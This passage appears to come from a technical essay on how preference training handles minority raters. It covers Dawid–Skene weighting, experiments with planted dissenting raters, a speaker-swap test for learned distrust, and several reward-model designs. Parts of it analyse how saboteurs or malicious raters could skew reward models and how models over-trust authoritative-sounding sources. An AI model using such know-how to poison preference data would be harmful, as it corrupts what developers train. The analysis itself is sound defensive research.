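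Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as evidence that treating all raters as interchangeable gives unstable judgements too much influence. But the scale may explain part of the pattern. If someone scores nearly every request above 90, those scores can't differ by 15 points from one request to the next, so strict raters will look consistent almost automatically. The researchers found that demographic background, ideology and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which is evidence against the idea that the filter mainly removed one social group. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

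A rater can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. The eight lay raters in the drug case share a stable misconception, so they would pass each time the test was repeated. Raters who each interpret "helpful" differently but consistently would also pass, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

A researcher can sometimes work out what rule a consistent rater is following. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to mark which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, each text contained. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's past labels to find which concepts led that rater to call a text unsafe.

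These models predicted the labels of AI raters with more than 80% accuracy and recovered differences that the researchers had built into artificial raters. They can help show whether someone misunderstood the task, read an ambiguous instruction differently or had different values. They would help less with the pharmacists, unless the list included the interaction between those two drugs.

### Planting a minority in the training data

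Existing datasets rarely show both that a minority is right and how its votes affected training. An experimenter can control both by creating ten artificial raters. Eight would follow a plausible misconception, and two would answer every question correctly. A control condition would replace those two with raters who dissent equally often but on randomly chosen questions.

With the numbers from the Dawid–Skene example, the two correct raters dissent together on the same 20 of 100 pairs, all about drug interactions. Each noise rater dissents on a random 20 of the 100. A third version keeps every vote from the first but shuffles the raters' names, so that different people dissent on each drug question. The table shows the expected results if the reward model can recognise drug-interaction questions from their text:

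| Source of the dissent | Predicted support for the lay answer on drug questions | Dawid–Skene weight of a dissenting rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct raters | 80% | 1.39 |
| Two noise raters | 96% | 1.39 |
| Correct votes with shuffled names | 80% | 3.18 |

If models from the first two versions both predicted 96% support on new drug questions, training would have lost the minority's pattern and kept only the overall rate of dissent. Different predictions would show that the reward model had learned where the minority disagrees. Dawid–Skene gives the correct raters and the noise raters the same weight because both groups disagree with the majority equally often.

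Shuffling the raters' names should not change the result of pooled training, which never uses them. It does change the weights in Dawid–Skene, which tracks who cast each vote. When the same two of the ten raters cast all the dissenting votes, they have 7% of the total weight. After shuffling, each rater dissents four times, and the two dissenters on any question have 20%. Since the contents of the votes are the same, the difference measures the penalty for dissenting consistently.

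The experimenter should also plant a coherent minority that is wrong. If its votes had the same effect as those of the correct minority, the procedure would be responding to the pattern of votes and not to their accuracy. The effects could differ if the language model already knew some of the answers from pretraining.

These comparisons require the model's scores or probabilities as well as its answers. At β = 0.1, policies trained on 80% and 96% support would both choose the lay answer more than 99.999% of the time, so their replies would look identical. A larger dissenting minority would also make differences easier to detect.

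### Changing who makes the objection

Measuring learned distrust requires a speaker-swap test, in which an assistant reads the same criticism with different descriptions of the critic. The prompt might introduce four reviewers and summarise their earlier votes. The critic usually voted with the other three in one version and alone in the second. In both, the critic was right on 18 of 20 separate questions with verified answers. The critic then objects to a new answer, on which nobody else has commented.

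The researcher also makes the critic a pharmacist in half the prompts and a patient in the other half. Within each group, half the criticisms are correct. This gives eight combinations. The researcher then measures how often the assistant accepts the criticism.

Dissent appears only in the critic's history because a dispute over the current answer would also change the evidence. An assistant that sides with three reviewers against one may be following the majority, and existing conformity experiments can't distinguish this from distrust of the dissenter. In this test, the critic's accuracy and argument stay the same, and the assistant sees no other opinions. If it accepts a frequent dissenter's correct criticisms less often, that would be evidence of learned distrust. If it accepts only the incorrect ones less often, it might be checking the dissenter's claims more carefully.

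The closest existing experiment comes from Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and then made their own. In some trials one source was alone against the other three. The researchers measured that source's influence as

(model's estimate − others' average) / (source's estimate − others' average)

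which is 0 if the model follows the other sources and 1 if it follows the lone source. In one example, the others put customer retention at about 82%, the lone analyst put it at 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52–55%. The analyst's influence was therefore between 0.82 and 0.91.

Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source was most credible. When the lone source gave only a bare claim, the models chose it in 7% to 36% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. When it described a plausible method, they chose it in 62% to 98%. The models evidently didn't dismiss every lone dissenter, but they trusted technical language too much. They chose the lone source in 76% to 100% of trials when its statistics were impossible, even though the same models could often spot the flaw when they saw the claim by itself.

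A speaker-swap test should include each criticism without attributing it to a speaker, to check whether the assistant can tell correct criticisms from incorrect ones. Pradhan and Goley's influence measure is unsuitable for comparing a lone source with one that has allies, because the gap in its denominator shrinks as more sources join the first. Pradhan and Goley warn against reading such differences as changes in trust. Acceptance rates don't have this problem.

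### Keeping everything else the same

Small differences in wording could produce a false result. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) gave a model notes arguing for wrong answers. Attributing a note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points, or 25 if the note included a rationale. Assertive phrasing raised it by 16 points without a rationale and 27 with one. If the dissenter in a speaker-swap test said "I think" and the majority member did not, the effect of that wording could be mistaken for distrust of the dissenter.

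*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) introduces the speaker in one sentence and gives the claim in another, so that only the introduction changes. This separation is useful because even a single word can affect the result. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models committed to a view far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement, and the effect came from the word "your". The effect was much weaker in newer models, so results from older ones may not carry over.

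The test needs to balance expert and lay versions across dissenting and agreeing evaluators, because a large effect of expertise could hide a small penalty for dissent. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attributed wrong answers to people with different levels of expertise. DeepSeek-R1's loss of accuracy on medical questions grew from 2 points at the lowest level to 36 at the highest.

A critic's role can also suit some subjects better than others. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models generally rated vague spiritual statements as more credible from a guru than from a scientist. Rewriting the statements in the language of physics sharply changed the guru's rating but had little effect on the scientist's. A test that used only drug questions might therefore measure how well "pharmacist" fits the subject. Adding questions outside the pharmacist's expertise would show whether the title itself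 makes the difference.

### The number of trials

A modest penalty takes many trials to detect. Suppose an assistant accepts 50% of criticisms from people who usually vote with the majority and 45% of the same criticisms from frequent dissenters. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

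or about 3,120 in total. The trials should use many different criticisms, because repeating one criticism 1,560 times would show only how the assistant handles that one. Using every criticism in both versions usually reduces the number needed, since some criticisms are easier to accept than others.

To find out whether preference training caused the penalty, the researcher has to run the test on copies of the model saved before and after that training. Detecting a 5-point change in the penalty takes about twice as many trials per group as detecting a 5-point penalty in one copy, or roughly 12,500 across the two groups and two copies. The researcher should also record the probabilities the model gives to accepting and rejecting each criticism, because training can make a model more confident in its own answers without changing how it treats dissenters.

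A before-and-after comparison can't identify which part of preference training caused any distrust. Running the speaker-swap test on models trained with planted minorities would help. If distrust appeared after training with two coherent dissenters but not after training with two noise raters, the pattern of dissent in the votes would be the likely cause. If it appeared equally in both, the researcher would have to look for another cause, such as how the preferred answers in the training data treated people who objected.

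## Training designs that give dissent more weight

In the drug case, eight lay raters prefer the reassuring answer A and two pharmacists prefer the warning B. A developer who wants the pharmacists to have more influence can change what the reward model predicts, what policy training maximises, how much each rater counts, or what happens when a qualified person objects. The table lists what each of the main designs needs beyond anonymous comparisons and what it would do in this case.

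| Design | Extra data | Result in the drug case |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a spread of scores | Several ratings per answer, ideally with their strength | A keeps the higher average, but B wins if the developer penalises disagreement enough |
| Predict each type of rater | Several comparisons from each rater | A for people who choose like the lay raters, B for people who choose like the pharmacists |
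| Appoint a jury | Raters' characteristics | Depends on how many seats go to pharmacists |
| Protect the worst-served group | Group membership | An even mix of A and B, under one way of scaling the scores |
| Weight raters by verified accuracy | Questions with known answers | B, if the weights are specific to the subject |
| Let objections block an answer | Qualified reviewers | B, if the pharmacists count as qualified |

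A design that strengthens a well-informed minority may also strengthen a careless or malicious one. Most of these designs can't tell the two apart.

### Predicting a spread of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number. A distributional reward model gives it a range of possible scores, which should be wide when raters disagree about the answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count result, also proposed this design. In one version, the model predicts a mean score μ and a spread s (a standard deviation) for each answer, and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula

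P(a rater prefers A to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. This version needs only ordinary comparisons, but they give it little to work with. An eight-to-two vote fixes the fraction inside the brackets at 0.84. A lead of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1 fits the votes perfectly, and so does a lead of 8.4 with a combined spread of 10. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that a broad class of methods, including most practical ones, cannot reliably estimate from anonymous choices how much score gaps vary between types of people. A model trained on such choices therefore has to rely on assumptions about the shape of the spread.

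Zhang and colleagues' version needs more information, with several raters per comparison and a record of whether each found the better answer slightly or significantly better. It treats the difference between two answers' scores as a bell curve and divides the curve into regions. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and spreads to match the predicted shares of these labels to the raters' actual labels as closely as possible.

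If all ten raters in the drug case marked their preference as slight, the best fit would put A ahead by about 0.6, with a combined spread of about 0.75. If the two pharmacists instead marked theirs as significant, A's lead would shrink to about 0.35 and the spread would grow to about 1.25. The vote is eight to two in both cases, but the second fit reflects the minority's strong objection.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on the two datasets they had used to study disagreement. The table shows how often each model predicted a rater's choice, and the AUROC for telling sharply divided comparisons from agreed ones, where guessing scores 0.5:

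| Reward model | MultiPref: choices predicted | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: choices predicted | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

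Zhang and colleagues report that the best distributional model improved on ordinary reward models by 0.16, and on MultiPref it did so without reducing accuracy. But a score of 0.615 is not far above guessing, so a developer who used the model to choose disputed items for an expert would still miss many of them.

One way for a developer to act on disagreement is to subtract a multiple of the spread in an answer's ratings from their mean, so that policy training avoids answers that some people might score very low. Suppose the lay raters give the reassurance 4 out of 5 and the warning 3, while the pharmacists give them 1 and 4. The reassurance has a mean of 3.4 and a spread of 1.2, and the warning has a mean of 3.2 and a spread of 0.4. Subtracting one spread leaves 2.2 for the reassurance and 2.8 for the warning, so the warning now ranks higher.

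Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this kind of caution to reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. They report that it sharply reduced how often the models preferred harmful answers when given jailbreak prompts. Such answers score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so their scores are widely spread.

The same rule helps people who strongly dislike an answer, but it can hurt a minority who strongly need an answer that others find mildly annoying. In the earlier Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a mean benefit of 1.2 units and a spread of 4.4. Subtracting one spread from the mean gives −3.2, so the assistant would leave the grant out.

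Penalizing disagreement among raters also helps saboteurs. If two saboteurs rated an accurate warning 1 out of 5 and a dangerous reassurance 4, while the other eight raters gave the warning 4 and the reassurance 3, the reassurance would win despite its lower average because its ratings vary less. The penalty depends on how much raters disagree, regardless of who is right.

Collecting several human ratings for every comparison is expensive. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, replaced them with ten artificial votes from a language model, Llama 3 70B. If k of n votes go to A, they calculate a margin m = |k − n/2| / (n/2), which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight to two and 0 for an even split. The loss becomes

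−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) − m )

which pushes the scores further apart when the votes agree. On 150 test comparisons, three people estimated how ten others would vote. For questions with several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. For questions with one correct answer it hardly changed, going from 0.802 to 0.799.

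In the drug case, the result of this method would depend on how accurate Llama is about the tablets. If it reproduced the lay misconception, all ten synthetic votes might go to A, and the margin of 1 would push A's score further ahead. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic votes may misrepresent people and that their method doesn't settle how to treat minority views fairly.

### Predicting each type of rater

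A spread can show that some raters dislike an answer, but it can't predict what a particular person would choose. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, tried to do that without asking people about themselves. A network called an encoder reads several of a person's earlier comparisons and produces a code z, a list of numbers that summarises their preferences. The reward model then uses this code:

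P(this person prefers A to B) = σ( r(A, z) − r(B, z) )

Because a few comparisons fit many codes, the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes. Training maximises the average log probability of the person's choices over this distribution, minus a KL penalty that keeps it close to a standard one. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but doesn't need names or demographic data.

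One comparison is rarely enough to identify a rater's type. Suppose 20% of raters are pharmacists, and that when the cautious answer is correct, pharmacists choose it 95% of the time and lay raters 30%. After one cautious choice, the probability that a rater is a pharmacist rises to 44%. It reaches 71% after two and 89% after three. But this calculation assumes there are only two types of rater. Someone who simply likes cautious answers would make the same choices and receive much the same code, even if they knew nothing about medicine.

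Scores for different people may also have different scales, since comparisons reveal only the gaps between scores. If one person's scores ranged from −1 to 1 and another's from −20 to 20, policy training would respond mostly to the second person's. Poddar and colleagues limit the scale by using a pairwise classifier, which predicts whether a person would prefer one answer to another.

They report that their reward models predicted preferences 10–25% better than existing methods across several language datasets. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that this work relied on simulated disagreements, whose causes and frequencies the researchers chose. Real raters may not divide into types as neatly.

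In the drug case, a model of this kind could learn both the pharmacists' view and the lay raters' view. An assistant that adapted to each user would then warn users whose choices resembled the pharmacists', most of whom would already agree with the warning. It would reassure users whose choices resembled the lay raters', including most of the patients who need the warning.

Supporters of personalisation accept that it needs limits. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that personalisation can serve minorities better without making the assistant worse for anyone else, for example by adjusting how technical or formal an answer is. She also lists risks, including filter bubbles and psychological manipulation, and proposes keeping the same safety constraints for everyone. Under that proposal, the drug warning would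 reach every patient only if the developer had already classified it as a safety matter. Shirali and colleagues also say a single policy may be better when a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

An earlier design lets the developer choose whose predicted judgement counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that predicts how each person in a dataset would label a new item. The developer assigns jury seats to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws jurors to fill those seats and averages their predicted decisions. It then takes the median of these averages so that an unusual draw has little effect.

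If two of ten seats went to pharmacists and everyone voted as in the drug case, the jury would choose A by eight to two. With six pharmacists, it would choose B by six to four. A developer could use the jury's verdict as a training label for a reward model. This makes it visible who the developer has decided should count, but it doesn't determine the right number of pharmacists. It also can't add expertise that the dataset lacks. If the dataset had only two pharmacists, six seats would still reflect the judgement of two people.

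### Protecting the worst-served group

Some designs keep a single assistant for everyone but change what policy training maximises. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group of raters and then looks for the policy that gives the worst-served group the highest score. As Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe it, the objective is

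max over policies π of min over groups g of { average of r_g under π − β · KL(π, ρ) }

where r_g is the score from group g's reward model and the last term is the usual KL penalty. The developer has to know each rater's group or infer it from their choices.

Suppose the lay raters' model scores A at 1.5 and B at −1.5, while the pharmacists' model does the opposite. If the assistant gave either answer more than half the time, the group that prefers the other answer would have the lower average score. The best policy therefore gives each answer half the time, provided the reference model favors neither answer. This would be true even if pharmacists were only 2% of the raters, because the objective doesn't depend on group size.

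This design strongly protects a minority, but it is also risky. If the two dissenters were malicious and preferred dangerous answers, the assistant would give a dangerous answer half the time.

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that comparisons don't show which group is worse off. Adding the same number to all of one group's scores doesn't change how well they fit its votes, but it does change the MaxMin result, which depends on comparing that group's scores with another's:

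| Points added to both of the pharmacists' scores | Pharmacists' scores for A and B | How often the assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4.5 and −1.5 | Almost never |
| 0 | −1.5 and 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.5 and 2.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.5 and 4.5 | Almost always |

The pharmacists' votes are the same in every row. Mukherjee and colleagues recognise the problem and avoid it by assuming that every score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer. This makes the comparison between groups well defined, but it then depends on the chosen features as well as the votes.

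How the developer draws the groups matters as much, because protecting groups helps dissenters only when the groups separate raters who disagree. If the ten raters were divided by age into two groups of five, with one pharmacist in each, both groups would prefer A by four votes to one. MaxMin would then provide the reassurance, since even the worst-served group would want it.

Small groups also provide little data. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted concise text. MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority roughly level with the majority only when the minority made up about 20% of the data. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate, so policy training maximised poor estimates of what the minority wanted.

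Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups value many of the same things in different proportions. It learns K shared features from everybody's comparisons and gives each group its own weights:

r_g(answer) = w_g1 · f₁(answer) + … + w_gK · f_K(answer)

Each group's weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. The features might be clarity, brevity and accuracy, but the model learns them from the data, so they need not match any familiar quality. Because the groups share these features, the minority's few comparisons are needed mainly to estimate its weights. The bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of that group's number of comparisons if each group has a separate model, and with the square root of the total number if the groups share features. If the minority made 100 of 10,000 comparisons, sharing features would make its bound about ten times smaller,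 other things being equal.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the simulated majority cared mainly about brevity, and the minority mainly wanted answers that proceeded by asking guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. For comparison, a policy trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics:

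| Minority share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The largest gain was in mathematics with a 5% minority. Judged by the minority's standard, the trained policy beat the one trained on true scores on 25.3% of questions, up from 4.9%. MaxMin did better in mathematics with minorities of 15% and 20%, so shared features aren't always an advantage once a group has enough data of its own. MaxMin's score also fell when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which a shortage of minority data can't explain.

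In the drug case, SharedRep-RLHF would help if the shared features included one like "mentions a dangerous interaction". But lay raters provide most of the data, and their choices don't depend on that feature, so a model with few features might leave it out. The method works best for minorities who give different weight to qualities that the majority also notices, whereas the pharmacists notice something the lay raters don't.

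A simpler design stops after training separate reward models. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) describe one, Preference-Aware RLHF, in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. It summarises the answers each rater preferred, clusters the raters and fits one reward model per cluster with a standard loss. They tested it on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones.

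| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Best-served group | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 46.9% | 56.2% | 40.3% |
| One model per cluster | 67.9% | 73.1% | 63.5% |

Separate models raised accuracy for every group and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The pooled model was easy to beat, though, since random guessing would have been right about half the time. Gopinadh and colleagues label one group the majority and the others minorities, but all three were the same size, so the experiment can't show how the benefit depends on group size.

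They didn't train a policy either. In the drug case, their method would ideally produce one reward model that prefers A and another that prefers B. The developer would still have to choose which one to use to train the assistant.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores gives the same ranking whatever constants the developer adds to each group's scores. A weighted sum keeps the ranking because adding a constant to one group's scores changes every answer's total by the same amount. They recommend the plain average across people, which accounts for how strongly each group prefers an answer.

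The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from consistency. Suppose that, over many similar questions, each lay rater chooses the reassuring answer 65% of the time and each pharmacist chooses the warning 95% of the time. The lay raters' gap is then 0.62 points in favour of A, and the pharmacists' is 2.94 in favour of B. With eight lay raters and two pharmacists, A gets 53% of the votes, but the average gap is

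0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94 = −0.09

so B has the higher average score. If the lay raters chose A 70% of the time, A would win on both counts. In the original drug case, all eight lay raters chose A. If they were that consistent across similar questions, the formula would treat their misconception as a strong preference and they would win easily.

The method can also change the result on ordinary questions of taste. Shirali and colleagues analysed a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Under Borda count, the third option on the scale came first, although it was no group's favourite. Under the average score, the winner was "not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice.

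Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to calculate this average. With pairs of comparisons from the same person, a developer can use Shirali and colleagues' approximate correction to DPO, which estimates how much people's preferences vary. An exact version of DPO needs a verdict from every type of rater on every comparison, and it can learn only from comparisons on which all the types agree.

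When every disputed comparison is discarded, the remaining agreements still reflect how strongly the minority prefers its answer. With the percentages above, one lay rater and one pharmacist would both choose A on 3.25% of questions and both choose B on 33.25%. Their agreed verdicts therefore favour B by about 10 to 1, which reflects the sum of their two score gaps. However, this method discards nearly two thirds of the comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact loss of this kind can use the disputed ones. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type of rater and average the scores, which takes more compute and storage.

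A developer could also train an assistant to give answers in proportion to the shares of opinion among evaluators, as Soft Preference Learning does at one setting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for doing this, partly because conventional methods are open to strategic voting. The paper also describes a setting that moves smoothly from proportional answers towards the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats each alternative head-to-head.

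Proportionality limits a malicious group's influence, since 2% of raters could control only about 2% of the answers, compared with half under MaxMin. But A is the Condorcet winner in the drug case, so this setting could only move the assistant from reassuring four in five patients towards reassuring all of them.

### Weighting raters by verified accuracy

If the aim is to get facts right, the developer can set each rater's weight from questions with independently known answers. The weight w multiplies that rater's part of the loss:

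L = −Σ w · log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

With only the ten votes on the drug question, B scores higher when the pharmacists' total weight exceeds the lay raters', so each pharmacist must count for more than four lay raters. If the lay raters are right on 55% of the verified questions and the pharmacists on 95%, the Dawid–Skene formula log(a/(1−a)) gives each lay rater a weight of 0.20 and each pharmacist 2.94. The eight lay raters then total 1.6 and the two pharmacists 5.9, which puts B's score 1.3 points ahead. Policy training sharpens this lead, just as it sharpened the lay raters' lead when it nearly eliminated the pharmacists' view. When β is 0.1 and the reference model is indifferent, the odds in favour of the warning become more than 400,000 to 1.

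Verified answers alone aren't enough. In the earlier Dawid–Skene example, they would raise each pharmacist's weight to 4.60 and lower each lay rater's to 1.39, but the eight lay raters would still outweigh the two pharmacists.

The developer can correct this in two ways. The first is to calculate accuracy separately for each topic. The lay raters were always wrong on the 20 pairs about drug interactions, so their weight there should be zero or negative. The second is to allow for shared mistakes. If the eight lay raters always agree, their votes contain no more information than one vote. Counting each group once gives 1.39 for A and 4.60 for B, so the warning wins.

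Measuring each rater's accuracy by subject requires many more test questions. With five questions in each of 20 subjects, every rater would have to answer 100. Five questions also give only a rough estimate of accuracy in a subject, because someone guessing between two answers would get at least four right 19% of the time. A developer could partly make up for this by using what the language model has already learned, as REALM appears to do.

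Weighting raters by their credentials is cheaper. If each pharmacist counts for five lay raters on questions about medicines, B gets ten votes to A's eight. B's lead of 0.22 becomes odds of about 9 to 1 after policy training at β = 0.1, so about one patient in ten would still receive the reassurance. At a weight of four, the scores would be equal. A licence doesn't determine the right weight, and the extra weight gives more influence to the profession's preference for cautious wording as well as to pharmacists' knowledge of drug interactions.

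Weighting raters by consistency would filter out raters who click at random but not the eight lay raters, so A would still win. This weighting can supplement verified answers on factual questions but can't replace them.

Of the designs covered so far, weighting raters by verified accuracy best answers the objection that these designs protect careless or malicious raters, because such raters lose influence when they get questions with known answers wrong. It works only if raters can't recognise the test questions, since a saboteur who recognised them would answer them honestly and lie on the rest. It also doesn't help with questions of taste.

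### Letting an objection block an answer or a release

Even when an expert's vote counts for more, enough other votes can overrule it. A blocking rule instead gives certain people the power to stop an answer, or a whole model, whatever the others prefer. OpenAI moved toward such a rule after withdrawing its GPT-4o update.

For individual answers, a developer could train a second model to predict whether a qualified reviewer would object, and subtract a penalty from the reward:

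adjusted score = r(answer) − c · P(a qualified reviewer objects)

If the predicted chance of an objection is 90% for the reassurance and 5% for the warning, any c above about 1.6 outweighs A's lead of 1.39 points. As c grows very large, the method approaches an absolute veto. The method requires reviewers' objections on enough examples for the second model to detect similar problems in new answers.

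Objections also include false alarms, and their number grows with the number of reviewers. Suppose ten independent reviewers examine each model before release. Each notices a serious problem 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound model 2% of the time. The result depends on how many objections it takes to stop the release:

| Objections needed | Serious problems caught | Sound models blocked |
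|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 18% |
| 2 | 85% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 62% | 0.1% |

Letting any one reviewer veto a release catches nearly every problem, but it also blocks almost a fifth of sound models and allows one malicious reviewer to stop every release. Requiring two objections greatly reduces both risks, but it misses problems that only one reviewer is trained to see. Lone experts, whom the rule was designed to protect, would still be overruled in those cases.

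A less drastic rule is to have an objection trigger a review. If a pharmacist objects to the reassurance, someone checks the interaction in a reference work before the answer enters the training data. A false alarm then takes the time of one check, and a malicious reviewer can cause delays but can't decide the outcome. Requiring a written reason would make the check easier. The rule is less useful for vague concerns like those about GPT-4o.

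The developer still has to decide who is qualified to object. If anyone could, lay raters might block the warning because they found it frightening, and pharmacists might block the reassurance, so the model could only refuse to discuss medicines. Zhang and colleagues mention a broadly similar policy, in which an assistant refuses whenever any user thinks it should.

They also found that common automated tests penalise such a policy. They had a language model judge pairs in which one answer complied with a request, the other refused, and human raters disagreed. The model chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and rated the rest as ties.

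Zhang and colleagues also used their distributional reward model to find the 50 most disputed prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark based on real requests. On 21 of these prompts, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge always scored the compliant answers higher. On six ambiguous prompts, one model asked the user for clarification, and it lost five times. A developer who adopted a blocking rule could therefore see its assistant's benchmark scores fall and conclude that the rule had made the assistant worse. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing disputed prompts from such benchmarks or reporting them separately.

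### Designs for learned distrust

The experiments described above measured how well models predicted choices, detected disputes, resisted harmful requests or satisfied simulated groups. None measured whether an assistant treats people as less credible because they often dissent, so success on these measures doesn't rule out that a model has learned to distrust them.

Conditioning on the rater is the design most relevant to this problem because it adapts the assistant to a particular person. But the assistant adapts to that person's preferences, so it could agree with a dissenting user without judging their argument more fairly.

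A developer could target learned distrust directly with pairs of training examples built like the speaker-swap test. If p(dissenter) and p(member) are the probabilities that the assistant accepts the criticism, the developer could add to the loss

γ · ( log[p(dissenter) / (1 − p(dissenter))] − log[p(member) / (1 − p(member))] )²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the assistant treats both people alike. Accepting every criticism, or rejecting every one, would also make it zero, so training would have to keep rewarding the assistant for telling correct criticisms from incorrect ones.

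This design requires equal treatment only for people with equally good records. The assistant could still trust an accurate critic more than an inaccurate one, so careless critics wouldn't get the protection that a veto gives them. Outside the training examples, however, the assistant would seldom see anyone's record. If frequent dissenters were wrong more often in some setting, treating them like everyone else would make the assistant somewhat less accurate there, and the developer would have to decide whether fairness to the dissenters who are right justifies that loss.
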